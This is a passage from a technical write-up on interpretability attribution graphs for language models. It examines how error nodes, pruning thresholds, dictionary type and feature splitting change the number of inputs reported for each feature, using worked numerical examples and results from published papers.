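| "Musicians" feature | +4.0 (0.80) | −1.0 (0.20) | | |
| "Keyboard" feature | | +1.0 (0.25) | +3.0 (0.75) | |
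| Logit for "piano" | | −1.0 (0.20) | +1.0 (0.20) | +3.0 (0.60) |

The influence of each node on the logit is the sum over paths of one, two and three steps:

| Source | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Keyboard" feature | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| "Musicians" feature | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Embedding of "pianist" | 0 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Error node | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.48 |

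For example, the 0.45 is the musicians feature's influence on the logit through the keyboard feature (0.75 × 0.60). The musicians feature has more total influence than the keyboard feature, even though its direct edge to the logit is only a third as large.

### Completeness and replacement scores

Every walk ends at an embedding or an error node, so the influences of these two groups add up to 1. The replacement score is the embeddings' share, which is 0.52 here. This means that about half of the influence on the answer traces back to the words of the prompt through features alone, and the remaining 48% starts at error nodes.

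The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node that has inputs, let f be the share of its normalised input that comes from features and embeddings. In the example, f is 0.80 for the logit, 0.75 for the keyboard feature and 0.80 for the musicians feature. The score is the average of f, where each feature's weight is its influence on the logit and the logit's own weight is 1:

completeness = (1 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.65 × 0.80) / (1 + 0.60 + 0.65) ≈ 0.79

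The same graph therefore scores 0.79 for completeness and 0.52 for replacement. Replacement is lower because it counts only paths that avoid errors all the way back to the prompt. If 80% of the input at every step came from non-error nodes and all paths had the same length, completeness would be 80% at any length, but replacement would be 64% (0.8 × 0.8) for two steps and 41% for four. This is a simplification, because real paths differ in length and in how much error they meet at each step.

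An exact relation follows from the random walk. A walk can reach an error at most once, because it stops there, and the chance that it does so is 1 minus the replacement score. Completeness is the fraction of all steps that don't land on an error. Therefore

1 − completeness = (1 − replacement) / (average number of steps)

In the example, the walk takes 2.25 steps on average, and 0.48 / 2.25 is 0.21, as expected. So a replacement score can be low either because errors supply a lot of input at each step or because the paths are long.

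Ameisen and colleagues publish two graphs that differ mainly in their paths. Both are for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", whose next word is "telephone". Each graph uses 10 million features for the 18-layer model.

| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| PLT | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Errors supply about a fifth of the weighted input in both graphs. The relation above gives an average of about two steps for the CLT and nearly three for the PLT, because one CLT feature can replace several PLT features in a row. The published graphs are pruned, and the removed nodes count as errors when a pruned graph is scored. If the two scores were computed on the pruned graphs, the full graphs would score higher.

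Completeness is the more useful of the two for counting a feature's inputs, because it averages the share we want to know. But it gives the most weight to the nodes that most influence the answer. In the five-node example, the logit, which isn't a feature, has 44% of the total weight. A feature with little influence could receive 90% of its input from errors and hardly affect the score. For counting the inputs of a particular feature, that feature's own f is the better measure.

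Neither score measures what the method leaves out by freezing attention. Ameisen and colleagues give the example prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Its graph has edges from features for the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word. A graph like this could have very little error input and still omit the main step.

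### Scores on different models

Ameisen and colleagues averaged both scores over 260 short prompts from ordinary training text, without pruning the graphs. Moving from a PLT to a CLT improved the scores more than any other change in method. Using more features also improved them a lot, with diminishing returns.

Zhuo and colleagues compared four CLTs on the same 100 prompts. They kept only prompts where Qwen3-8B-Base assigned the correct next token a probability below about 82%, and where that token was fairly rare and hadn't already appeared in the prompt.

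| Dictionary | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Per-Layer TopK activates ten features at every layer. Cross-Layer BatchTopK shares one budget among all layers and all tokens in a training batch. A single prompt has no such batch, so this version needs fixed thresholds after training, which activate fewer features than intended. The JumpReLU dictionary had a target of 360 active features but ended up with 452.

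Cross-Layer TopK had the best scores, but 38% of the influence on the answer still started at error nodes. It beat Per-Layer TopK by only 0.008 in completeness, which may not mean much because Zhuo and colleagues don't report error bars. Its lead of 0.04 in replacement is more substantial.

Scores on smaller open models are higher. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026), which presents an open-source library for training CLTs, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Its dictionaries explain 70% to 80% of the variance. In both papers, the share of weighted input that comes from errors (5% to 11%) is much smaller than the share of variance left unexplained (20% to 32%), partly because embeddings count as explained input and have no reconstruction error. Features may also read mostly from directions that the dictionary reconstructs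 well.

Better reconstruction doesn't always lead to a better replacement score. Lindsey and colleagues found that the two are closely correlated within one type of dictionary, but that the relationship differs between types. Adding a direct linear connection from a PLT's input to its output reduced the reconstruction error on GPT-2 without improving the replacement score. They suspect that the linear connection also carries errors forward from earlier layers. They also trained a dictionary of this kind further so that replacing the MLPs with it would change GPT-2's predictions less. The divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

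Comparisons between papers need some care. Lindsey and colleagues used 260 hand-picked prompts. They put an end-of-text marker before each prompt and left the marker out of the attribution, because GPT-2's first token has unusually large activations. Neuronpedia, a website where users can build and edit graphs, uses the same two names for scores that cover a selected part of a graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* defines these scores as crediting only features that belong to a group, so they aren't comparable with scores for a full graph.

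### When inputs cancel

Both scores use absolute values, which can make the error share look smaller than it is. Each error node sums everything missing at one layer and token, so positive and negative parts have already cancelled inside it. Each feature enters the total separately, so the features' absolute values add up even when their effects cancel.

If the earlier feature, with 5 strong inputs of 1.0 and 500 weak inputs of 0.01, half of them negative, also receives +2.0 from an error node, the absolute total is 12 and the error supplies 17% of it. If a smaller dictionary had not learned the 500 weak features, and all of them came from the same layer and token as the error, their contributions would cancel inside the error node, which would stay at +2.0. The absolute total would then be 7 and the error's share 29%. The model is the same in both cases and the 500 features have no net effect,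 but including them lowers the error share by 12 percentage points.

JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction in the comparison by Zhuo and colleagues but the second-best replacement score. They attribute the high score to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths through features. Some of those extra paths could come from weak inputs that cancel each other out, in which case the higher score wouldn't mean the graph explains more.

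Absolute values can also overstate the influence of errors, because a feature receives input from many error nodes whose contributions can cancel. If each of the 160 error nodes in the earlier estimate contributed 0.05 with a random sign, their absolute total would be 8.0, but their sum would typically be about 0.6. A feature with another 8.0 of positive input from features would then have an error share of 50%, even though errors barely change its activation.

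Setting negative edges to zero, the simpler option that Ameisen and colleagues mention, doesn't solve the problem. In the five-node graph, two of the three edges from the error node are negative, and removing them is the only reason the replacement score rises from 0.52 to 0.81 and completeness from 0.79 to 0.93.

For a single feature, it would be more informative to add up the signed error inputs and check whether the feature would be active without them. In the first pianist example, the error node supplied 0.9 of a total absolute input of 6.3, or 14%. Without it, the keyboard feature's pre-activation would fall from 3.8 to 2.9, well above the threshold of 1.0. If the threshold had been 3.0, the error share would still have been 14%, but the feature would have been inactive without the error node.

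### Prompts with mostly error nodes

Averages also hide prompts on which the method fails. Ameisen and colleagues describe a harmful request disguised with scrambled letters and capitals. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, and the graph has features related to refusal at the start of the reply. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph doesn't show what activated those features. A count of their inputs would be nearly meaningless, because most of the edges from the request would come from error nodes, which have no labels.

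Ameisen and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the scrambled text is so unlike the text the dictionary was trained on. Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes block the important circuits in many other cases.

A dictionary's error can grow quickly when its input changes. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained one SAE on the vectors of single tokens and another on averages over a whole turn of conversation. The single-token SAE had a normalised squared error of 0.162 on single tokens and 0.355 on averages. The turn-averaged SAE had an error of 0.097 on averages but 1.799 on single tokens, where always outputting zero would give an error of 1. Replacing tokens with averages is a bigger change than most unusual prompts would cause, but the comparison shows that a low error on familiar input guarantees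 little about unfamiliar input. It is therefore worth checking the error share on an unusual prompt before counting a feature's inputs there.

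## How do pruning thresholds change the number of inputs reported?

Even on a prompt with few errors, a graph with the 930,000 edges estimated earlier is too large to read, so readers see only the inputs to a feature that remain after pruning. Pruning keeps nodes and edges mainly according to how much they affect the model's answer, which can differ a lot from how much an input affects the feature it enters.

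### The pruning algorithm

Ameisen and colleagues prune nodes first and edges second:

1. Compute each node's influence on the logits, over all paths.
2. Sort the nodes by influence and keep the top ones, up to 80% of the sum of all influences.
3. In the smaller graph, rescale each node's remaining inputs so that they sum to 1 again, and recompute the influences.
4. Give each edge a score, which is its share of the target's remaining input multiplied by the target's influence. For a logit, use its probability in place of its influence.
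5. Sort the edges by score and keep the top ones until they make up 98% of the total score.

The 80% is a share of the sum over all nodes, so a path adds to the sum once for every node on it. Step 2 keeps the nodes that receive 80% of the visits in the random walk that starts at the logit. Removing any node on a walk breaks that walk, so fewer than 80% of the walks may remain complete. Ameisen and colleagues say that the thresholds correspond only very roughly to the percentage of influence that pruning preserves.

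Pruning can remove a node where many walks end. In the five-node pianist graph, the influences were 0.65 for the musicians feature, 0.60 for the keyboard feature, 0.52 for the embedding of "pianist" and 0.48 for the error node, which sum to 2.25. The first three make up 79% of the sum, so an 80% threshold keeps them and removes the error node. The error node received only 21% of the visits, although 48% of all walks ended there.

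After step 3 rescales the remaining inputs, the graph no longer shows this loss. Before pruning, the keyboard feature received 75% of its input from the musicians feature and 25% from the error node. After rescaling, its only input is the musicians feature, which supplies 100%.

The same thing can happen to a tail of weak inputs. The earlier feature had 5 strong and 500 weak inputs, and each strong input supplied 10% of the total. If step 2 removes the sources of all the weak inputs, each strong input's share rises to 20%. The pruned graph then shows five inputs that account for all of the feature's input, although they supplied only half of the absolute input before pruning.

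### Error and token nodes

In the pianist example, the error node was ranked against the other nodes and could be pruned. The pseudocode that Ameisen and colleagues publish also ranks all nodes in one list, without exempting errors or tokens. But the pseudocode must be incomplete. Step 2 gives the logits an influence of zero, so they would rank last and the program would delete the outputs it is supposed to explain. A working version must exempt at least the logits, and it could exempt other nodes as well.

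The circuit-tracer library by Hanna and colleagues has default thresholds of 80% and 98%, but its documentation doesn't specify how it treats errors and tokens either. *DifFRACT*, the work on image-generating diffusion models, states that it keeps every error node and ranks the input embeddings together with the features.

This choice can determine whether most of a feature's inputs are other features or error nodes. The ninth-layer feature in the earlier estimate had about 1,010 inputs, made up of 830 features, 160 error nodes (16%) and 20 embeddings. If step 2 removed nine tenths of the features but kept all the errors and embeddings, 83 features would remain and errors would make up about 60% of the inputs before edge pruning. If step 2 instead removed nine tenths of all three, about 100 inputs would remain and errors would still be 16% of them.

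### Influential features keep more inputs

Edge pruning applies one cutoff to the whole graph. Suppose that two features each have an input that supplies 5% of their total, and that their influences on the logit are 0.60 and 0.06. The scores of the two edges are

0.05 × 0.60 = 0.030

0.05 × 0.06 = 0.003

A cutoff of 0.01 keeps the first edge and removes the second only because the first edge's target matters more to the answer. The two inputs are equally important to their targets.

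This also limits how many inputs a feature can have. An edge survives only if its share is at least the cutoff divided by the target's influence, which is 1.7% for the first feature and 17% for the second. The shares sum to 1, so

maximum in-degree = influence of the feature / cutoff

The first feature can have at most 60 reported inputs and the second at most 6, however many they really have. A feature with an influence below 0.01 can't have any reported inputs.

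The next table applies this to the feature with 5 strong and 500 weak inputs, assuming that node pruning removed none of them. Each strong input supplies 10% of the total and each weak one 0.1%.

| Influence of the feature | Inputs kept at a cutoff of 0.01 | Inputs kept at a cutoff of 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5 | 505 |
| 0.06 | 0 | 5 |

The same list of edge weights can therefore give a reported in-degree of 505, 5 or 0, depending on the cutoff. The cutoff is the score of the last edge needed to reach 98%, so it differs from graph to graph, and papers rarely mention it.

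The 98% threshold applies to the total score of all edges, so a single feature can lose all of its inputs. The shares into each node sum to 1, so the scores of the edges into a node add up to that node's influence. Keeping 98% of the total score therefore keeps 98% of the input on average across nodes, weighted by influence. If a graph has a logit with a score of 1, a feature with an influence of 0.60 and another with 0.02, the total is 1.62. Dropping every input of the last feature removes 1.2% of that total, which is within the 2% that the algorithm may discard.

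Node pruning is also more likely to keep the inputs of influential features. A source that supplies a share p of the input to a feature with influence I has an influence of at least p × I through that feature alone. The main inputs of a very influential feature are therefore unlikely to be pruned. An input to a feature with little influence may survive only if its source also affects the answer by another route.

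### The choice of output

A feature's influence depends on the output that the graph explains, so its reported in-degree does too. Suppose the keyboard feature has an influence of 0.60 on "piano" and 0.06 on "table". A graph for "piano" could keep the feature's 5% input while a graph for "table" drops it, even though the edge weight is the same in both.

Most graphs cover several possible next words. Hanna and Ameisen include the most likely ones until they reach 95% of the probability, or the top ten if that is fewer, and circuit-tracer does the same by default. If "piano" has a probability of 0.5, and the keyboard feature has an influence of 0.6 on "piano" and 0.06 on each of the other words, its average influence is 0.33. At a cutoff of 0.01, its maximum in-degree would fall from 60 in a graph for "piano" alone to 33 in a graph for all the words, though the cutoff would probably change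 as well.

One solution is to start the graph at the feature itself. *DifFRACT* does this by building each graph to explain one feature at one position. That feature has the highest possible score, so pruning doesn't remove its inputs just because the feature has little effect on the final image. Features further back in the graph can still lose inputs this way, because the algorithm scores them by their influence on the starting feature. Circuit-tracer also lets users choose their own targets, though its documentation describes these as particular logits or directions in the model's internal vectors.

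### How much the counts fall

With the default thresholds, Ameisen and colleagues typically see pruning reduce the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. The average number of inputs per node therefore falls by a factor of about 50. In the estimate for a 20-token prompt, features had 530 inputs on average before pruning, so about 11 would remain.

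Most of that drop probably comes from node pruning. If the surviving nodes are as densely connected as the rest, keeping a tenth of the nodes keeps about a hundredth of the edges, because both ends of an edge must survive. Edge pruning then accounts for only a further factor of five. On these assumptions, node pruning cuts the average feature from 530 inputs to 53, and edge pruning cuts it from 53 to 11. Node pruning, the larger cut, selects nodes by their influence on the answer, so an input's contribution to a particular feature counts only as part of its source's influence.

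Ameisen and colleagues say that pruned graphs still often contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A graph with 300 nodes and 10,000 edges has about 33 inputs per node on average, and one with 500 nodes and 50,000 edges has 100. The average over features alone is somewhat higher.

These averages are well above 11, mostly because the graphs are larger. A graph with n nodes after pruning had about 10n before, with at most 50n² edges, so a 500-fold reduction leaves at most n²/10 edges. A pruned graph would need about 320 nodes to have 10,000 edges, but the 20-token estimate leaves only about 210 nodes. Larger graphs therefore have more inputs per node even at the same thresholds. Ameisen and colleagues also note that the reductions are sensitive to prompt length, so 10 and 500 are only rough guides for any one graph.

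### One prompt at four thresholds

Ameisen and colleagues publish four versions of the graph for another acronym prompt, each with a different pruning threshold. Pruned nodes count as errors in the completeness scores. The last column is calculated from the node count, because a graph with n nodes has at most n(n − 1)/2 edges, or an average of (n − 1)/2 per node.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness | Highest possible average in-degree |
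|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | 117.5 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 | 68 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 27 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 | 13 |

At a threshold of 0.7, the average in-degree on this prompt cannot exceed 13, regardless of what the model computes. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 gives 4.3 times as many nodes. If the same fraction of possible edges survives in both graphs, the average in-degree also rises about 4.3 times.

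The additional nodes contribute less and less. Between thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8, the graph gains 28 nodes and completeness rises by 12 percentage points, or 0.43 points per node. The next 82 nodes add 13 points, or 0.16 each, and the last 99 add 4 points, or 0.04 each. One would expect this from a long tail of nodes with little influence, but it doesn't show whether each feature also has a long tail of inputs, because the minor nodes could each feed a different feature.

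Default completeness is 0.70, so although the edge threshold is 98%, the surviving nodes supply only about 70% of the input on this prompt, weighted by influence. The rest comes from errors or pruned nodes. Keeping more nodes should not lower completeness, so the unpruned graph probably scores at least 0.87. Pruning would then account for at least 17 of the 30 missing points. Counting a feature's inputs in the default graph is therefore closer to measuring its effective in-degree at 70% than at 98%. The two measures still differ somewhat, because effective in-degree counts the largest inputs to each feature, while pruning tends to keep inputs from nodes that influence the answer.

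The table also allows a guess at the minimum influence a node needs to be kept. The influences in the CLT graph for the "telephone" prompt added up to about 2. If the same is true here, the 28 nodes between 0.7 and 0.8 have a combined influence of about 0.2, or 0.007 each on average, and the 82 nodes between 0.8 and 0.9 average about 0.0024 each. The default cutoff should lie between these two averages. In the earlier example, the input that supplied 5% of the less influential feature had an influence of at least 0.003, so it could easily fall on either side of the cutoff.

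Ameisen and colleagues call their pruning thresholds arbitrary. They chose them by hand to preserve important paths while keeping graphs small enough to interpret. This is a sensible way to design a diagram, but the number of inputs it shows for each feature depends partly on how much they thought a person could read.

### Thresholds in later papers

Most later work keeps the 80% threshold for nodes, and 98% for edges is also common. Hanna and Ameisen use both thresholds and say that pruning is often useful for visualisation. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* describes a fixed cutoff on edge weights when explaining its method, but reports using the same 80% and 98% thresholds in its experiments.

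Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) use pruning thresholds of 80% and 95% in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained small language models on different mixtures of five languages and used attribution graphs to find out whether the models process all five with the same features.

| Work | Node threshold | Edge threshold | Other choices that affect size |
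|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 80% | 98% | Adaptive search for some longer prompts |
| Hanna and Ameisen | 80% | 98% | At most 7,500 feature nodes |
| *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* | 80% | 98% | At most 7,500 feature nodes |
| Harrasse and colleagues | 80% | 95% | Some published graphs pruned at 50% |
| *DifFRACT* | 80%, separately for image and text | 98% | At most 1,000 backward passes, positions merged |

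Lowering the threshold from 98% to 95% removes only the weakest remaining edges, but these may be the most numerous, so the count can fall substantially. Suppose a graph of 300 nodes has 1,000 strong edges that carry 90% of the total score, and 9,000 equally weak ones that share the remaining 10%. A threshold of 98% keeps 8,200 edges, or about 27 per node. A threshold of 95% keeps 5,500, or about 18 per node. If the graph had hardly any weak edges, the two thresholds would give almost the same count.

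Harrasse and colleagues also show French, English and German graphs pruned at 50%. In the acronym example, a threshold of 0.7 already left only 27 nodes. Graphs pruned this heavily can serve their purpose of showing which language features matter most to the answer, but they give very little information about how many inputs those features have.

### Limits before pruning

Pruning thresholds account for only part of the reduction, because many programs never build the full graph. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues can use an adaptive search that starts at the logits and repeatedly computes the inputs of whichever nodes seem most influential. The search stops after a set number of nodes and treats the unexplored ones as errors. An unexplored feature then has no incoming edges in the data, although it may have hundreds in the model. Including such features in an average would make it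 too low.

A cap on the number of feature nodes can remove far more of them than the thresholds do, so a paper that gives only its thresholds can leave out the more important setting. The vision-language experiments use a version of the open model Gemma 3 with 34 layers. Each layer's transcoder keeps up to 48 features active per token, or 1,632 over all layers, and an image takes up 256 tokens. A single image can therefore activate up to about 418,000 feature nodes, and a cap of 7,500 keeps fewer than 2% of them. The 80% threshold then reduces the number by a factor of only about 4, usually to fewer than 2,000.

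*DifFRACT* shows how much these earlier steps can change the effect of pruning. It runs at most 1,000 backward passes, so it computes inputs for at most 1,000 nodes. Along the way, it drops weak contributions and combines the edges from unexplored features into extra error nodes. It then merges all positions of the same feature into one node by adding up their contributions. This merging shrinks a typical graph for an image feature from about 10,000 nodes to about 1,000. A feature that is active in a hundred places in the image then counts as one input instead of a hundred, which is often what a reader wants. But positive and negative contributions from different places can cancel in the sum.

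Before pruning, a graph in *DifFRACT* has around 900 to 1,000 nodes and 270,000 to 410,000 edges, or roughly 300 to 400 inputs per node. Pruning cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 2.4 and the number of edges by a factor of 10, so the average number of inputs per node falls by a factor of about 4, to between 70 and 100. In the language models of Ameisen and colleagues, it falls by a factor of about 50, although the thresholds are nominally the same. Much of the difference probably comes from the earlier limits, which had already removed many of the nodes that pruning would normally remove, and from the rule that error nodes always stay.

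*DifFRACT* also measures how far the sum of a feature's remaining contributions is from the original sum after pruning. Pruning reduced the number of edges tenfold but increased the average relative error by only about 4 percentage points, which suggests that most of the removed edges had little net effect. However, the error uses signed sums, so the loss in absolute input could be much larger. The result also comes from a graph that earlier steps had already cut down.

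### What to report with an in-degree

For an in-degree to be comparable with another paper's, a reader needs to know how the researchers built the graph as well as how they pruned it. The paper should therefore state:

- which outputs the graph explains, and how it weights them;
- any cap, search budget or minimum edge size that applied before pruning;
- both pruning thresholds, and whether error and token nodes were exempt;
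- whether it took absolute values or set negative edges to zero;
- whether it merged token positions or grouped similar features;
- whether the average includes nodes that can't have inputs, or whose inputs nobody computed.

Two papers with identical settings could still report different in-degrees because one used longer prompts or studied more influential features. A count such as twelve inputs could describe almost any feature, so the most helpful addition would be the share of each feature's original input that the listed inputs supply, calculated before any pruning or rescaling. For example, if twelve listed inputs supply 63% of a feature's total absolute input and errors supply another 15%, readers can work out that the remaining 22% comes from inputs that the researchers could have listed.

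## Does the kind of dictionary change the count?

Two papers could match on all of these settings and still report different numbers of inputs per feature if their graphs use different units. The main choices are cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and the model's own neurons. Even with the same kind of dictionary, the count depends on how finely training divides concepts into features and whether the researchers group similar features afterwards.

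### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders

The clearest measured difference between CLTs and PLTs is the length of their paths. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of the prompt tokens' influence reaches the logit in one step, two steps and so on, excluding paths that start at error nodes. In the five-node pianist graph, the embedding had an influence of 0.16 over two steps and 0.36 over three, so its average path length would be (2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36) / 0.52, or about 2.7. On one example prompt, an analogy between capital cities, the average was 2.3 for a CLT with 10 million features and 3.7 for PLTs with the same total number of features.

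Repetition accounts for much of the gap. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contains a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the CLT graph, Copenhagen features appear only at layer 1. A likely reason is that the residual stream tends to grow from layer to layer, so anything an early layer wrote becomes a smaller part of the total. If later layers still use "Copenhagen", the model has to write it again, more strongly. A PLT needs a new feature for each rewrite.

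Switching from a PLT to a CLT can raise or lower the number of inputs per feature. The CLT's shorter paths mean that each feature receives directly what used to arrive through intermediate steps. But a PLT feature can also receive direct edges from every earlier layer, through the residual stream, so a CLT changes how much arrives by each route without adding new routes.

Suppose seven PLT Copenhagen features, one at each of layers 1 to 7, each add 1.0 to a Denmark feature at layer 8. The Denmark feature has seven inputs, and its effective in-degree at 80% is six. If a single CLT feature at layer 1 makes all seven contributions instead, one edge of 7.0 replaces the seven edges, and both numbers fall to one.

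The opposite can happen when the PLT has a useful intermediate feature. Suppose three features feed an "answer with a country" feature, which supplies all the input to a later target, so the target has one input. A CLT might not learn the intermediate feature, and instead have the three earlier features write its output directly. The target then has three inputs, and the path is one step shorter. The sparsity penalty encourages this because one fewer feature is active, but it works only if the three contributions can simply be added, with no threshold in between.

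Ameisen and colleagues compare CLTs and PLTs on path length, completeness and replacement but don't give in-degrees for either, so their results don't show which of the two effects is larger.

The collapsed chain may also have been real computation. In the PLT graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this reinforcement. If the model works this way, the CLT's shorter list of inputs is wrong, even though it is easier to read. But if the PLT dictionary has failed to learn one of the seven features in the chain, the path back to the prompt breaks at that point.

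*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* gives some evidence against the cross-layer shortcuts. It examines two public CLTs, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B, and computes the share of each feature's squared decoder length that goes to later layers. The larger this share, the less the feature resembles any neuron in the layer where it reads, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 depending on the model and layer. The paper takes this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections don't match the model's own computation. But a feature that stands in for seven MLPs would hardly resemble a single neuron in one of them, even if it summarised all seven correctly, so the correlation seems weak evidence on its own.

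### Neurons as units

Neurons avoid the question of whether a dictionary has learned the right units, since they are parts of the model itself. A graph that includes all of them also has no reconstruction error. The obvious cost is their number. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers with 10,240 neurons each, so a unit in the eighteenth layer, on the twentieth token, has 17 layers and 20 tokens of possible sources:

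| Units | Active per layer and token | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 10,240 | 3,481,600 |
| The 64 strongest neurons | 64 | 21,760 |
| Sparser public transcoder | 47 | 15,980 |
| Denser public transcoder | 154 | 52,360 |

The transcoders are PLTs from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 collection. The sparsified-MLP study measured their L0 at a single layer, and the table is based on the assumption that it is the same at all layers. The number of units allowed to be active affects the raw count far more here than whether those units are neurons or features. Replacing the sparser transcoder with the denser one more than triples the count, while replacing the sparser one with 64 neurons raises the count by about a third.

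Researchers disagree about whether a few dozen neurons per layer are good enough. Ameisen and colleagues compared their transcoders with neurons, setting to zero every neuron whose activation fell below a fixed threshold. Cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer transcoders on reconstruction and interpretability, and both did much better than the neurons. Arora and colleagues (2026) later built circuits from neurons using attribution methods developed for transcoders. According to the sparsified-MLP study, these circuits were in some settings as sparse and faithful as circuits of learned features.

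Differences in how studies choose neurons may explain part of the disagreement. The sparsified-MLP study found that activations in Qwen 3 can grow by a factor of ten between early and late layers. A single cutoff that suits the late layers would therefore remove nearly everything from the early ones. The study instead keeps a fixed number of the strongest neurons at each layer. It also trains a small linear correction to the output of the remaining neurons, which makes a big difference.

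With the correction, a model that runs on its strongest neurons matches the original's next-token predictions more closely than one that runs on transcoders, even though the neuron version's MLP outputs are less accurate. On 30 prompts, at between 10 and 100 active units per token, the Gemma Scope transcoders still had higher replacement scores (the share of influence that traces back to the prompt) than neurons did. TopK transcoders did not, so the advantage depends on the dictionary's training method.

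### Transcoder features that are really neurons

The choice between neurons and features matters less if many features are copies of neurons. To find the copies, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* has to give each neuron a direction that one can compare with a feature's encoder vector. Many current models use gated MLPs, where a neuron's activation is

a_i = σ(g_i) × u_i

Here g_i and u_i are two weighted sums of the MLP's input, and σ(g_i) is close to g_i when g_i is large and positive, and close to zero when g_i is very negative. A strong positive activation depends mostly on the sum of the two weight vectors, and a strong negative one on their difference. The study therefore splits each neuron in two by sign, so that each half has one input direction and one output direction.

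A transcoder feature counts as a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above a cutoff, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with those of the same neuron. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and close to 0 for most random pairs. Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but are active more than ten times as often as other features. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, they made up 9% of the sparser transcoder's features and 64% of its activations.

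Neuron features are also common in attribution graphs. The study built up to 200 graphs for each transcoder and kept only the 100 or 10 most influential features on each token, depending on the column below. The percentages are the share of feature nodes in the first and last thirds of the layers that are neuron features.

| Transcoder | Early, 100 kept | Early, 10 kept | Late, 100 kept | Late, 10 kept |
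|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 25% | 13% | 60% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 11% | 70% | 77% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 29% | 14% | 59% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B (CLT) | 17% | 10% | 49% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (CLT) | 10% | 13% | 39% | 38% |

Harder pruning changes the share of neuron features in the late layers by only a few percentage points for most models, so these features aren't just minor nodes that pruning would remove. Qwen 3 14B is an exception, and it also has a larger share of neuron features in its middle layers (over 60%) than in its late ones.

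A researcher who switched from a transcoder to neurons would probably find many of the same late-layer inputs, but the number of inputs could still differ on any given prompt. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature was typically active only about a third as often as its neuron, so the neuron graph can have an input where the transcoder graph has none. A neuron counted as active when it was among the 32 strongest in its layer.

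The early layers are different, because transcoders learn many specific features there that no single neuron matches. The study tested how well units could tell 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security", from texts with only one of the words. It scored them by AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron scored 0.891 on average, one transcoder feature scored 0.988, and a combination of eight neurons scored 0.991. Where a later feature depends on a phrase like this, a neuron graph may need several neurons as inputs in place of one transcoder feature.

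A transcoder doesn't always shorten the list. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three relevant neurons activate at layer 22. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the last to words that sound like "red", such as "Teddy". The graph built with a Gemma Scope transcoder has three features at this point, one for each neuron. In a TopK transcoder, two of the features are more specific to "red" than any of the neurons, and each one's decoder vector can be rebuilt fairly well from four neurons. But both are active at once, along with a copy of the neuron for words that sound like "red", so the graph still has three nodes, although the features are easier to interpret.

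Retraining a transcoder can also change which inputs appear. The study compared pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In a pair with about 260,000 features each, only 20,400 features in one transcoder had a close match in the other, and 12,600 of those were neuron features. The matched features supplied about a fifth of all activations at that layer. If a feature's inputs were typical of these activations, only about a fifth of them would reappear after retraining. The number of inputs might hardly change, since L0 is the same in both runs. JumpReLU transcoders of the same size were more consistent, with about 67,000 matches.

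### Feature splitting

A larger dictionary often divides a broad concept into narrower ones, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues tested for it with twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". A general feature for saying "during" should have been active on all twelve, but no feature was, and the features that fired became narrower as the CLT grew.

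Splitting a feature raises the count on a single prompt only if several of its variants are active together. Suppose a small dictionary has one "say during" feature that adds 3.0 to some later feature, and a larger dictionary splits it into six variants.

| Dictionary | Inputs on one prompt | Inputs over all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One general feature | 1 | 1 |
| Six variants, one active at a time | 1 | 6 |
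| Six variants, two active at a time | 2 | 6 |

In the second row, a graph for one prompt does not show that the target has connections to six variants. In the last row, each active variant might add 1.5, so the total input stays at 3.0 while the number of inputs doubles.

Counting rules that ignore small inputs don't correct for feature splitting. If a dictionary splits every input into k equal parts that are all active together, the participation ratio rises exactly k-fold and the effective in-degree about k-fold, even though the target's activation stays the same.

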